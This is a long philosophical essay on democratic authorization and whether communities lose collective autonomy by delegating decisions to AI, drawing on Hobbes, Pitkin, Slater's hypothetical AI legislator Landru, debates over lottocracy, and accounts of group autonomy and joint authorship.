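# Democratic authorization and the delegation of collective decisions to AI

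## What it means to authorize a decision and to delegate one

Democratic authorization is the act, usually a vote, by which a community adopts a decision as its own and accepts responsibility for it. To delegate a decision is to give someone or something else the power to make it. Philosophers developed both ideas with kings, parliaments and officials in mind. The ideas now also apply to artificial intelligence (AI), which can draft and apply rules and may one day write better laws than a legislature. Schneier and Sanders (2025) observe in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that AI already pervades many parts of democratic government, largely without public notice or consent.

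An invented example helps to distinguish these ideas. The town of Millford owns its waterworks and must set its water charges: a fixed fee per household, a price per cubic meter and a discount for people who cannot pay. Its elected council has an AI system, which it could use in four ways.

1. The AI summarizes the evidence on leaks, costs and household incomes. The council debates it and sets the charges.
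2. The AI drafts the whole ordinance, figures included. The council votes to adopt it or to reject it.
3. The council enacts limits, say a price between $1 and $2 per cubic meter. Within them the AI sets the charges every quarter, and the council can take the power back at any meeting.
4. The AI sets the charges. Nobody votes, either on the charges or on the AI's power to set them.

The AI is advising the council when it drafts an ordinance, but the council has delegated the decision when it lets the AI set prices within enacted limits. The test is what happens if the council does nothing. If the council ignores a draft, the draft has no force and last year's charges stand. A price set under the enacted limits binds every household on the day the AI issues it, and stays in force unless the council stops it.

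Having the power to decide is different from having influence over the decision. A summary that leaves out what tenants pay could affect the price as much as a badly drafted ordinance could. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) discusses COMPAS, a program that gives American judges risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. The judges still decide whom to detain, but the paper argues that using COMPAS moved some of the state's power to Northpointe, the company behind it. Likewise, a council that passes every draft without reading it still has the power to decide but no longer uses it.

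Real law already contains something close to Millford's enacted limits. Section 2 of the United Kingdom's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions that would otherwise fall to the minister, provided one of the minister's officers is responsible for the computer's operation. Parliament passed that provision and can repeal it. Being responsible for the computer's operation is perhaps a little less than being responsible for each decision.

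When nobody votes, the word "delegation" may not apply. If the manager of the waterworks simply connected the AI to the billing system, nobody with the right to set the charges gave that right to the AI.

### Author and actor in Hobbes

Much of the vocabulary comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who took it from the stage and the law court. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, the sixteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he calls someone who speaks or acts for another an actor. Whoever owns those words and actions is the author. An actor with the author's commission acts "by authority", and a contract the actor then makes binds the author as if the author had made it.

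An author in this sense does not have to write anything. If Millford's AI composes every line of the ordinance and the council adopts it unchanged, the council is still its author. Calling whoever writes the text the "drafter" helps avoid confusion.

An agent's contracts bind the author, in Hobbes's words, "so far forth as is in their commission, but no further". If the council has capped the price at $2 and the AI charges $2.40, the council does not own that charge. Hobbes adds that when an actor only pretends to have authority, the act binds the actor alone. This rule would be little help to an overcharged household, because only a machine would owe it the money.

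Hobbes says that lifeless things can have representatives but cannot be authors. An overseer can act for a bridge and see to its upkeep, but the overseer's authority comes from the bridge's owners or governors. Similarly, a guardian may act for children and people who have lost their reason, but they become authors of the guardian's actions only if they later regain the use of reason and judge those actions reasonable.

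How much of this applies to AI is unclear. In Hobbes's examples, the lifeless thing is always what someone else represents, so they do not show that a machine could never be an actor. Software that can draft an ordinance also may not lack reason in the way a bridge does. Millford's case requires only a narrower point. Authority, for Hobbes, is the right to do an act, and the AI has no right to set the town's charges until someone who holds that right confers it.

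Authorization has to begin with Millford's many residents. Hobbes held that a multitude becomes one person when a single representative, either a man or an assembly, acts for all of it. Each member individually authorizes the representative and owns what it does, either without limit or within the limits of its commission. In an assembly, the majority's voice counts as the voice of all. Teaching notes from Pomona College distinguish three uses of authorization in this scheme: it can give the representative a right, make the author the owner of the representative's acts, and turn a crowd into something that can speak and act. Millford gets all three under the enacted limits: the residents elect a council that can act for the town, the council passes on a limited right to set prices, and the town owns the resulting prices.

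In *Hobbes's Concept of Representation—I*, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1964) called Hobbes's analysis both "temptingly plausible" and "peculiarly wrong". On his definition, the representative is free to use the right granted, while the represented must bear the consequences and the responsibility. In *Hobbes's Concept of Representation—II*, Pitkin (1964) described this as an "incomplete account" of what representation means. It covers how representation begins but not how a representative must behave afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, authorization provides no standard for judging a representative's conduct, only for judging whether the representative holds the position properly.

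Suppose the AI, staying inside the council's limits, charges tenants the whole cost of a new reservoir. The council has authorized every one of those charges and must answer for them. A tenant who thinks them unfair therefore can't complain that they were unauthorized, but can complain about what Pitkin calls substantive representation, meaning whether a representative's actions serve the interests of the represented. Pitkin also set accountability beside authorization, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane Mansbridge later divided accountability into explaining what one has done and facing a penalty for it. Pitkin's criticism is a serious problem for authorization as a complete theory of representation, but much less of a problem for the more modest claim that authorization determines whose decision something is.

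### Approval, consent and acceptance

Three other attitudes to a decision look like authorization, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Approval can come after a decision has taken effect. Suppose the manager, without instructions from anyone, lets the AI raise the price in April. In October the council sees that the accounts are healthy and passes a vote of thanks. The council approves of the price, but it did not decide what households paid all summer. It could go further in October and adopt the price as its own, which would make it answerable for the price from then on. Ratification, a yes-or-no vote on a text that someone else prepared, differs from both because the text has no force until the vote.

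People consent individually, but authorization can bind someone who never consented. A resident who voted against every sitting councillor and never agreed to any water charge still owes the bill that the council set. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, treats authorization as a relative of consent that is "more attenuated, institutionalised, and inherently collective". Both make permissible what would otherwise be wrong, both are in doubt when people do not know what they are agreeing to, and both can be withdrawn. Authorization also gives the holder of power the standing to issue directives that people have some reason to follow simply because the holder issued them, which consent need not do.

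Democratic authorization keeps Hobbes's idea that the represented own the act, but drops his requirement that every member of the multitude consent, which no modern town could meet. Stone and Mittelstadt add that valid consent must be informed and voluntary, and that someone with no reasonable alternative has not consented freely. Millford's households all depend on one set of pipes, so if the charges needed each household's consent, they would probably never be legitimate, whoever set them.

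Authorization does have to be public. Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 special litter constables, has a computer pick them at random, tells only the people chosen and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The passer-by cannot establish that the constable has any authority, so Lazar concludes that the town tried to authorize the constables and failed. A secret council resolution empowering Millford's AI would fail for the same reason.

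Acceptance is the public's willingness to go along with a decision. If a survey found that nine in ten residents were content to let the AI set the charges, it would have measured acceptance. A council might be wise to consider that result, but the respondents would not have handed over any power by answering. A forecast that the residents would have voted for the same price is instead a claim about hypothetical choice, which is what people would choose if asked.

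Dorfman and Harel (2024) argue in *A Public Conception of Political Authority* that an authority is legitimate when it acts "in our name" rather than "for us". Its rules are ours, and we are responsible for them, when they reflect our perspective. Voting may help the rules reflect it, but their account does not require a vote. They test the account on the story in Exodus in which the Israelites, on the traditional reading, promise to obey God's laws before they know what the laws are. The laws are presumably just, the people have agreed to them, and each may have had an equal say in agreeing. Dorfman and Harel still call the arrangement tyrannical, because the laws were made for the Israelites but not in their name.

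If Millford's residents voted to obey whatever charges the AI might set, for ever, their vote would look much like the Israelites' promise. But charges that reflected the residents' outlook might count as theirs without a vote, if the account's other conditions held, including effective mechanisms of representation. So the link between voting and ownership needs an argument, which a definition cannot supply.

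### Who holds power, how, and for what ends

Legitimacy here means the moral entitlement to hold power over others. Social scientists often use the word differently. For the sociologist Max Weber, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, a regime is legitimate when its members have a certain kind of faith in it. This definition depends on what people believe, and they can be mistaken. Stone and Mittelstadt cite Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which the public regarded as upstanding companies until their misconduct came to light.

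Stone and Mittelstadt expect such errors to be especially common with automated systems, partly because of what they call embeddedness. As an institution becomes part of daily life, people become less inclined to re-examine its right to be there. After ten years of punctual water bills, Millford's residents would probably be comfortable with the AI whether or not anyone had ever authorized it. High acceptance is thus weak evidence of legitimacy, though they do not dismiss it, because public opinion can put pressure on those who run such systems, and activists rely on that.

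David Beetham, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, takes a position in between. He judges an arrangement by whether people's own beliefs about justified power would support it, even if they have not noticed that they would. Hobbes does not help here, because he did not distinguish effective authority from legitimate authority. One can adopt his idea of owning an act and still make that distinction.

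The philosopher Seth Lazar sorts questions about power into three kinds, which Stone and Mittelstadt adopt. The "who" question is whether the right person or body holds the power. The "how" question is whether they use it in the right way, with notice, consistency and a chance to contest the result. The "what" question is whether they use it for acceptable ends. Lazar keeps "legitimacy" for the "how" question and calls the "who" question one of authority. Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as an answer to "who", which fits the definition above. Authorization answers the "who" question, but it leaves open whether Millford's charges are fair and whether a household can appeal against them.

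If the three are kept apart, no amount of skill or good intention entitles anyone to rule, a conclusion some philosophers resist. Stone and Mittelstadt defend it with the case of a friend who is bad with money. Even if you have a fine record as an investor, care about your friend and would choose better, you are not entitled to run your friend's finances. Joseph Raz takes a different view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, an authority is normally justified if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to work things out for themselves. If an AI weighed leaks, river levels and incomes better than any resident could, it might pass that test without a vote.

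The example of the friend does not quite meet Raz's challenge. Other people can leave a friend's savings to the friend, but someone has to set a water charge that binds every household. Lazar has a reason that fits the town better. Whoever sets the charge has power over neighbors who are supposed to be equals, and that power is easier to reconcile with their equality if it depends on their authorization and they can take it back. Neither he nor Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that unauthorized power is always impermissible. The apartheid state in South Africa was illegitimate, as Stone and Mittelstadt note, but it was still right for it to enforce the law against murder.

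Slater (2025) argues in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* that a community which let even an excellent AI make its important decisions would lose some of its autonomy, because it would no longer authorize them. A community has collective autonomy when it governs its own affairs through decisions that are its own. Does this require authorization? If a community gives up authorization and gets better laws in return, what has it lost? And if a vote is the remedy, how can people make a machine's draft their own by voting for it, when they did not write it and may only partly understand it?

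## The argument that a society must authorize its important decisions

Slater's argument about AI starts from lottocracy, a proposal to abolish elections and fill legislatures by lot, which the philosopher Alexander Guerrero has defended since 2014. Slater grants nearly everything Guerrero claims for it and shows that the same reasoning would favor a good enough AI. He then argues that both systems lack authorization.

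### Guerrero's case for lottocracy

In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* (2021), Guerrero argues that voters' ignorance creates a dilemma for elections. If elected politicians closely follow the views of badly informed voters, they will make bad policy. If they do not, the same ignorance protects them from scrutiny and makes them easy targets for what he calls capture, in which they use their positions to advance the interests of the powerful. He thinks capture is the likelier result. A Millford voter may not know how her councillor voted on the new reservoir, or may know nothing about reservoirs, or may know about both and still not know whether the vote was good for the town or for her. Any of these gaps can defeat what Guerrero calls meaningful accountability, because she can still vote the councillor out but lacks good information for deciding whether to do so.

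His remedy is many legislatures, each responsible for one subject, such as agriculture or health care. In the version that The Dish's *Legislation By Lotto* (2014) quotes, each has 300 members chosen by lot from all adult citizens. Members serve for three years, with 100 starting and 100 leaving each year. According to Slater, they would meet several times a year, consult experts and be paid well. Each member's small role is meant to deter capture. A wealthy donor who wins over a rising politician may get decades of influence over every area of policy, but winning over a member chosen by lot would bring only a small share of influence over one subject, for three years at most.

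Guerrero expects the laws to follow the public's views and values more closely, which he calls responsiveness, and to be better laws, which he calls good governance.

*Against Lottocracy* (Umbers 2018) questions whether either gain would appear. According to Slater's account of the objection, wealthy people could pay for favorable research by the experts who advise the legislatures, and lobbyists might find inexperienced members easier to mislead. Guerrero's 2024 book has a more elaborate design, with twenty legislatures of 450 members and a long "learning phase" before each vote. *Lottocracy*, a review of the book in Boston Review, points out that somebody has to write the proposals these legislatures consider, and that special interests would have the most time and money to do it.

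Slater assumes that lottocracy would work as promised. His objection is therefore more ambitious than those based on capture or competence, because no evidence about either could refute it.

### Landru

Slater then imagines a team of computer scientists, psychologists, political theorists and philosophers who build an AI to design legislation. He names it Landru, after a computer that makes all policy for a society in a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*. Landru learns what people want from surveys or social media, and nearly everyone agrees that its policies are far better than the politicians' own. The politicians begin to enact whatever it proposes. Years later, one politician departs from its advice with bad results, and the public is outraged. Citizens vote in a referendum to defer to Landru automatically. The politicians are no longer needed, and Landru makes all policy from then on, still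 drawing on the people's wishes and values.

Landru would probably do better than a lottocracy on Guerrero's two measures. It could give every citizen's view equal weight and change a policy the same week opinion changed, whereas a randomly chosen legislature would need months to learn its subject. It would also be cheaper. Slater stipulates that the machine respects rights and has no wish to dominate anyone, which removes the usual fears about being ruled by one.

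More generally, if responsiveness and good governance should determine how a society makes its laws, and someone builds an AI like Landru, then the society ought to use it. Slater assumes for the sake of argument that such an AI is possible, but he rejects the claim that these two values should determine how laws are made.

Boston Review raises a related objection to Guerrero. If the aim is to solve problems, and society can identify the experts who should instruct the randomly chosen legislators, it is unclear why the experts shouldn't decide themselves. Nobody would leave the design of a bridge to a random group of people who had listened to engineers' presentations.

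Guerrero does not hold the view that leads to Landru, as Slater acknowledges in a note calling it an oversimplification worth examining. Guerrero's 2014 article aims only to show that lottocracy "might be a normatively attractive alternative" to elections, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library. In 2021 Guerrero listed several more aims by which to judge institutions, including peace, fair cooperation, individual rights, social equality and "the development and protection of individual autonomy". He could therefore reject Landru without giving up lottocracy. But he would have to show that lottocracy does better than Landru on equality or autonomy, and the case against captured politicians does not help show that.

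The generalization also cannot refute anyone who is happy to live under Landru. Slater himself concludes only that either AI legislation is superior, at least in some areas, or good lawmaking requires more than Guerrero's two values. To make the second option more believable than the first, he has to say what else good lawmaking requires.

### The assistant

Slater approaches the argument through an example from office life. An assistant has some standing duties that leave room for discretion, such as formatting documents or choosing where to buy lunch. The assistant does other tasks only on request, such as arranging a meeting or ordering new furniture. Slater thinks the employer could rightly feel wronged if the assistant ordered furniture without being asked, even if it was exactly what the employer was about to request.

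Doing what the employer would have chosen is therefore not a substitute for having the employer's permission. Landru's laws are likewise supposed to be the ones the public would favor if it were fully informed and had time to deliberate. If the example is sound, matching those preferences would not entitle Landru to legislate.

The citizens voted for Landru, so the match is also not what makes their situation troubling. Slater therefore changes the example so that the employer tells the assistant to decide a wide range of matters, including important ones that an employer would normally handle. Nobody is wronged when the assistant decides them. Slater suggests that the employer might still feel that something is missing, because the employer has not made the decisions, even if the employer would have made the same ones.

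The two versions separate two things that authorization can do: make another's act permissible and make the decision one's own. A blanket permission clearly does the first, but Slater claims that it does the second poorly or not at all.

The example of an employer who "might still feel" a lack is fairly weak evidence, since many employers would feel relief. The intuition seems to depend on what the assistant decides. An employer who never thinks about office chairs has lost nothing worth having, but one whose assistant has chosen which business the firm is in, whom it hires and when to sell it is an employer only in name. This fits Slater's restriction to important decisions, and it also suggests that the intuition needs to be backed by a theory of which decisions matter and why.

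### From autonomy to authorization

Slater's theory is about autonomy and comes mainly from the philosopher Ben Colburn. For Colburn, autonomous people decide what is valuable and then live accordingly, through decisions that make them responsible for the shape of their lives.

1. The autonomy of a community matters, as the autonomy of a person does.
2. A community is autonomous to the extent that it is the author of its own life.
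3. It is the author only of what it is responsible for. Responsibility requires attributability, meaning that the outcome can be traced to the community's own choices, and liability for the consequences.
4. A decision that the community neither made nor ratified is not attributable to it.
5. Under Landru the community neither makes nor ratifies its important decisions.
6. So a community under Landru is not the author of its important decisions, and it loses autonomy.

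Slater treats the value of autonomy as uncontroversial and does not choose between explanations of it, but the choice matters here. On the view he attributes to John Stuart Mill, respect for autonomy brings benefits such as greater utility. Landru's policies are excellent by stipulation, so people would enjoy much of that benefit anyway, apart from whatever they gain from deciding for themselves. On the view he attributes to Kant, autonomy is valuable in itself, so good policies cannot replace it, though they might outweigh it. Slater gives no method for weighing a benefit such as halving child poverty against a loss of self-government. He concludes only that people who value their autonomy "should be careful not to sacrifice that along the way".

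Guerrero could also accept that autonomy matters and still resist the first premise, because his list of aims mentions the autonomy of individuals. A lottocracy that gave people better schools and firmer rights might give each of them more control over their own lives. Someone who still considered this an overall loss of autonomy would have to value the community's autonomy separately.

Slater does treat it as separate, and he assumes that accounts of personal autonomy carry over to groups. He supports this mostly by pointing to how people talk, for instance when they say that the United Kingdom voted the Conservatives out in 2024. This is thin support, because people also talk this way about things that aren't agents, as when they say that markets are nervous. He admits that he cannot do justice to the debate about whether groups are agents at all. The assumption does help him answer an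 old objection to theories that base democracy on freedom, which Umbers (2017) describes in *The Institutions of Democracy*. The objection is that a choice is free when its outcome depends on the chooser's will alone, but the outcome of an election depends on everybody's. If the chooser is the community, the objection no longer applies, though a resident on the losing side may then wonder what good the community's autonomy does her.

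The choice of Colburn's theory of autonomy matters as much as the step from persons to groups. Slater distinguishes theories based on reason, on motivation and on self-authorship. He says that a persuasive case for authorization is available on each, or at least on some versions of each, but he makes the case only for self-authorship. It looks harder to make on Gerald Dworkin's motivational theory, which requires authentic preferences, meaning ones that do not come from an alien source. A community under Landru might meet that requirement if its laws followed its authentic preferences and Landru did not manufacture them. Someone who prefers Dworkin's theory to Colburn's could therefore accept every detail of the story and see no loss of autonomy.

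The third premise has two parts, and the example of the assistant with blanket permission shows that one can hold without the other. If that assistant orders forty chairs, the employer has to pay for them. Hobbes would agree, since the order fell within the assistant's commission. A community that voted to defer to Landru would own Landru's laws in this sense and would have to answer for them. So people who grant a very general power still seem to be liable for how it is used.

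Attributability is easier to lose. Colburn requires that it be "recognizably our choices and actions" that make our lives what they are. The referendum explains why Landru sets the retirement age, but not why the age is 68 rather than 66, which depends on Landru's calculations. A lack of attributability is probably also the best interpretation of what the employer misses, since the employer must pay for the chairs but nothing about them reflects a choice the employer made. On this interpretation, Slater needs more than authorization in Hobbes's sense. The community must settle enough of the content for the result to count as its choice, and Slater adds that it must have some idea of the policies and the reasons for them. He leaves open how much content is enough, but says that in some contexts a general direction may do.

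Representative government may not meet this standard. Slater counts voting for representatives as authorization, but an elected parliament has something close to the assistant's blanket permission, since it may decide many important matters without asking anyone. Its voters may also know very little. Umbers cites a finding that 79% of Americans could not name either of their state's senators. If a community must have some understanding of a decision before the decision is attributable to it, many existing laws may be no more attributable to the public than Landru's would be.

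Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati, critics of lottocracy quoted in Boston Review, reply that by choosing some parties and programs over others, voters "shape the political/ideological space" in which representatives must work until the next election. Guerrero himself observes that a change of majority can reverse a legislature's position on war, abortion, immigration and the minimum wage almost at once. A voter who cannot name a senator may well know which party wants to raise the minimum wage. Elections therefore give policy a direction, even if they settle few details.

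Landru also gets direction from the public through its surveys, probably in more detail than elections provide. But people who answer a survey only report what they think, and Landru decides what to do with their answers, whereas a majority that votes a party out removes it however the party interprets the result. This seems enough to rank elections above Landru, though they still fall well short of the self-authorship that Colburn describes.

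The referendum in Slater's own story poses a problem for the fifth premise. Slater writes that how a society comes to be ruled by Landru is not very important to him, but it matters to his argument. In the referendum, the citizens themselves made one very large decision. If they can also reverse it and choose not to, one could say that they decide every year to keep Landru.

Slater replies that autonomy is usually a property of a life over a long period rather than of a single choice. A person who freely decided at twenty to obey a guru forever would hardly have led an autonomous life, even though the decision itself was autonomous. The public's role likewise "cannot be a one-time affair". This reply preserves his conclusion but changes his objection to Landru. He first objected that the citizens never authorized it, and now objects that they do so too seldom and in terms too general to make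 its laws their own. Slater therefore allows that rule by AI might be acceptable if people voted on it often enough, but he doesn't settle whether a vote every fifty years would be enough.

The same answer limits what the argument can prove. Autonomy comes in degrees, and Slater says we call someone autonomous above a certain threshold, which requires "enough decisions of enough importance". A community could then let an AI set the water charges, the bus timetable and the building code, and still govern itself. If only the threshold matters, each new delegation is harmless to self-government until one takes the community below it, and nobody can say in advance which one will. If degrees matter above the threshold too, every important delegation reduces autonomy, but a community could reasonably accept that loss for a much better law. Either way, the argument supports keeping enough important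 decisions, but it does not show that any particular decision must stay with the community. Slater doesn't list the important ones, and suggests only that they matter to people's lives and perhaps their identities.

Slater's article seems to have drawn no published reply so far. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks why a sophisticated AI process that tracks the population's wishes should not replace voting, and answers without any premise about self-authorship. It argues that legitimacy is rooted in informed consent to rules that are evident to all, and that a democratic state arguably requires individuals to share control equally. Someone who doubts that a community can be the author of its life could still reject Landru for lacking equal control, because nobody under Landru controls anything.

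*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that the usual standards of legitimacy apply with less force to ruling algorithms. Secrecy in a human government is objectionable because it leads officials to violate their duties to the public, and algorithms do not seem to be bound by such duties in the same way. The paper calls for new grounds for objecting to rule by algorithm. Slater's argument may provide one, because it concerns what a community has given up and would hold even if Landru had no duties to anyone.

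### Citizens chosen by lot

Slater argues that the public authorizes neither Landru's decisions nor those of a pure lottocracy. His argument is less obviously right about lottocracy. People chosen by lot are citizens too, and a random sample of citizens should resemble the public more closely than a parliament does. In the United States, according to Boston Review, the median member of Congress is more than twelve times as wealthy as the median household. If 450 ordinary people study a question and decide it, that may count as a decision by the public.

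Guerrero develops this thought in later work. The introduction to an interview with Guerrero (2025), *A Lottocratic Political System Would Empower Ordinary People*, describes his view that random selection would give ordinary people more influence over policy and help break the power of economic elites. He goes further in his book, arguing that lottocracy does no worse than elections on equality, accountability, participation or other political ideals, as Greene (2026) explains in *Lottocracy*, another review of the book. On participation, Guerrero says that a citizen would have about a 12% chance of serving in a lottocratic body at some point in life, which he thinks is worth more than a tiny chance of swinging an election.

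That figure presumably includes many local and regional bodies. The federal legislatures in the book would take in 3,000 new members a year, or 180,000 in sixty years. That is fewer than one American adult in a thousand, so nearly everyone would go their whole life without a turn at making national laws.

In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), Lafont objects that lottocracy is "rule of the minority" that leaves out those who are not selected, and holds that everyone subject to the law has an equal right to be a co-legislator. About 99.997% of citizens would have no direct influence over policy at any given time, according to a calculation in Boston Review. The same piece uses a hypothetical lottery to show that an equal chance of ruling is not the same as a share in ruling. The lottery gives everyone the same chance of being picked as a legislator at age eighteen but seats the winners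 for life, which permanently excludes almost everyone.

Umbers likewise argues that lottocratic systems establish objectionable social and political inequalities that democracies need not. But inequality may not be the only problem. Umbers's thesis describes the philosopher David Estlund's objection to purely egalitarian defenses of democracy: tossing a coin to choose a law treats everyone equally, yet few people think coin tosses are as good as democracy. The missing element might be authorization, since no one has decided anything. That would support Slater's argument, although a coin also lacks judgment, which people chosen by lot have.

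Greene adds a loss that is easy to miss when ideals are considered one at a time, as Guerrero does. A vote can express discontent and push a party to change its program, and its value may lie in doing both at once. Under lottocracy, a mass reform movement would have no organization through which to win power and change the country's course. This is perhaps the most important criticism for Slater's purposes, because members of a self-governing community should be able to change its direction by deciding to, and in a lottocracy they would have to wait and hope that the next draw favored them.

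Juries are the best counterexample. A court picks twelve people at random, they convict someone in the public's name, and no one thinks the verdict needs a popular vote. But a jury applies a law it did not make, to one case, under rules that an elected legislature can change. In this way it resembles the Millford AI, which sets prices within enacted limits. A lottocratic legislature would write the law itself, and nobody outside it would have a say unless its texts went to a public vote. Slater thinks such a vote would solve the problem.

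Being fellow citizens does not authorize the members of a lottocracy either, since a usurper can be a fellow citizen just as an elected senator can. For Hobbes, nobody acts in my name without a commission, however much they resemble me. The random draw gives no such commission. A referendum that set up the lottocracy could give one, but the lottocracy would then be in Landru's position, with a single sweeping authorization at the start and no later ones.

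Guerrero may not need to show that the public authorizes what the lottery's winners do. Greene reports that he compares them to the few unhurt survivors of a plane crash, who become responsible for everyone else and must use their best judgment. No one would accuse those survivors of lacking a mandate, but they are guardians, and the injured people they look after are not governing themselves. If the comparison holds, Guerrero's defense is that guardianship that is good and fairly distributed is worth having even without authorization, and Landru's supporters could say much the same. To claim more for lottocracy, he would have to explain how a decision by 450 members of a community can be the community's own act.

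## Whether a group can be autonomous and its members share in that

Slater's argument depends on two assumptions, that a community can govern itself somewhat as a person does and that its members have a stake in whether it does. Neither assumption is obvious. Millford has no mind apart from the minds of its residents, and a resident who voted against the new water charges may not feel that she has governed anything. Anyone who values collective autonomy has to explain what it means for a group to be autonomous and what a single member gains from it.

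### Three accounts of personal autonomy

Immanuel Kant, Gerald Dworkin and Joseph Raz defended well-known versions of the kinds of theory that Slater distinguishes, and each looks different when applied to a town.

For Kant, autonomous people legislate for themselves. They recognize through reason what the moral law requires, and make themselves act only on principles consistent with it. A group that was autonomous in this sense would adopt its rules because it saw for itself that they were right. If Millford gave poor households a larger discount because its AI recommended one, and nobody asked whether the discount was fair, the town might do the right thing without being autonomous.

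Dworkin's account concerns the structure of people's motives. Their preferences are authentic only if they want to have them and the preferences don't come from an alien source. A standard example of someone who fails the first condition is a smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes she didn't. To meet that condition, a group would need preferences about its own preferences. Millford might want cheap water and also want to be a town that cares more about its river than about its bills. It would fall short if it acted on its wish for cheap water while disowning that wish, or if a water company's advertising had planted the wish.

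Raz calls the autonomous person "part author" of their own life. Their choices shape it over many years, though never completely, since nobody chooses their parents or when they are born. Colburn's account, on which Slater relies, is of the same kind. A town would be self-authoring if its pipes, schools and taxes resulted largely from its own choices, given a climate and a history it did not choose.

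Wellman (2003), in *The Paradox of Group Autonomy*, defines group autonomy without relying on any of these theories. A group is autonomous when the group as a whole, rather than its individual members, has a "privileged position of dominion" over the group's affairs. People often treat groups as entitled to such autonomy. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) gives the example of the Navajo Nation choosing the language of instruction in its elementary schools. The choice affects English teachers and textbook sellers elsewhere, but it seems to be the Nation's alone to make, within the limits of justice. Harvard likewise turned away 35,315 applicants in 2016 without giving them a vote on its admissions policy.

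These examples support a group's claim against outsiders. They show much less about its members, because a kingdom can also keep foreigners out of its affairs while the king decides everything. Wellman asks whether one can explain why a group's self-determination deserves respect while holding that only individual persons matter ultimately. That requires showing how the town's autonomy is good for the people who live there.

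### A say without control

Many philosophers doubt that a group can be autonomous in a way its members share. I decide whom I marry, but I only have a say in what my country does. Niko Kolodny, Jason Brennan, Thomas Christiano and several others raise this objection, which is closely related to the objection from free choice that Umbers describes. Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff conclude that the value of democracy lies in equality instead. For Kolodny, democracy prevents a social hierarchy like hereditary caste. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), Viehoff argues that democratic decisions have authority because nobody has more of a say than anybody else, not because everybody has some say.

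A calculation shows how little control a say can be. Suppose Millford holds a referendum on its water charges in which one resident votes alongside 10,000 others. Her vote decides the result only if the others split exactly 5,000 to 5,000. If each of them independently votes yes with probability *p*, the chance of that is

C(10,000, 5,000) × *p*^5,000 × (1 − *p*)^5,000,

where the first term counts the ways of picking 5,000 yes-voters out of 10,000. If the others vote by tossing fair coins, the chance is about 0.8%, or once in 125 referendums. If each leans 52 to 48 toward yes, it falls to about 2.7 in a million. The expected number of yes votes is then 5,200, with a standard deviation of about 50, so a tie lies four standard deviations from what one would expect.

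The chance of a tie depends more on how far voters lean toward one side than on the size of the electorate. If 100 million other voters each decide by a fair coin flip, the chance is still about one in 12,500. If each instead has a 52 percent chance of voting for the same side, it is effectively zero.

Real voters do not know the lean in advance, which helps a little. If every lean between 48% and 52% were equally likely, the resident would break a tie among her 10,000 neighbors about once in 400 referendums. But nobody would call a person autonomous in love if she had one chance in 400 of deciding whom to marry.

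### Joint authorship

In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Adam Lovett and Jake Zuehl (2022) follow Raz in treating autonomy as authorship of one's life. They accept that no individual citizen controls political affairs, but argue that citizens can still be autonomous as joint authors of those affairs.

Their reply begins with causation. People must help cause what happens to be its authors, since merely liking how one's life has gone does not make one its author. A vote for the winning side is one of the many partial causes of the win, whether or not it was decisive. Denying this assumes that one event causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. But if eight people push a stalled car up a slope that six could have managed, each of the eight helped to move it.

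Contributing to an outcome is not enough to make a person its author, because people can contribute without having control, and authorship of private life does seem to need control. Lovett and Zuehl concede that this is a problem for any view that models political authorship on private authorship, since a state cannot carry out the separate intentions of millions of people who want different things. They argue instead that an outcome can express an intention that people share.

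For this they adapt the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. Take two people who paint their house blue. They have a joint intention to do so when three conditions hold:

1. Each of them aims that the two of them together paint the house blue.
2. Each has a plan for contributing, and the plans are compatible. One will paint the front and back, say, and the other the sides.
3. They respond to each other. Each will carry out their own part only if they think the other is ready to do theirs. In a larger group, most members must be disposed to act when, and only when, they think enough others will act for their own part to help.

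Neither painter has to want to paint the house alone, so their joint intention is more than two private intentions. When the attitudes bring about the result in the normal way, the people who hold them are its joint authors. The condition "in the normal way" excludes flukes and benevolent interference. If a third party constantly arranged for the house to turn blue whenever the couple wanted it blue, the color might not express their intention at all.

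A jazz quartet has the same structure. Each player aims for the group to play something beautiful together, each contributes a different sound, and when the drummer changes tempo, the clarinetist follows. Although no player controls the music, each is one of its authors. Lovett and Zuehl think this is good for each of them.

The laborers whom the pharaohs forced to build the pyramids also worked together, on compatible tasks, toward one result. Lovett and Zuehl deny that the laborers were its joint authors, because as a group they had no other option. They could not have agreed to build cylinders or go home to their farms, since anyone who began to organize the others would have been executed. The same reasoning applies to an army. American privates presumably shared their generals' aim of liberating France, but they could not have banded together to invade Belgium instead without facing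 a court-martial.

So authorship depends on having options that the people choosing consider both diverse and decent. People have little authorship over their breakfast if they must choose among five hundred nearly identical cereals, or over their career if the only alternative to becoming an engineer is being shot. Lovett and Zuehl apply this even when people get what they voted for. They regard voters' authorship as impaired if a country elects a right-wing party but a foreign power would have staged a coup had the Communists won.

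The intentions must also be authentic, a condition that incorporates part of Dworkin's account. People manipulated into their convictions are poorly placed to author anything, but they do not necessarily forfeit the vote. Parents may owe their adult children the freedom to make their own decisions even when the children's wishes are not really their own, and Lovett and Zuehl think that citizens may have a similar claim.

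Their political example is Social Security, the American pension system. Suppose that by 1932 many Democratic voters aimed to create it together, planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt, and were disposed to do so if they thought enough others might. If those attitudes produced Roosevelt's victory, the congressional majorities of 1934, and then the law of 1935, those voters were joint authors of Social Security.

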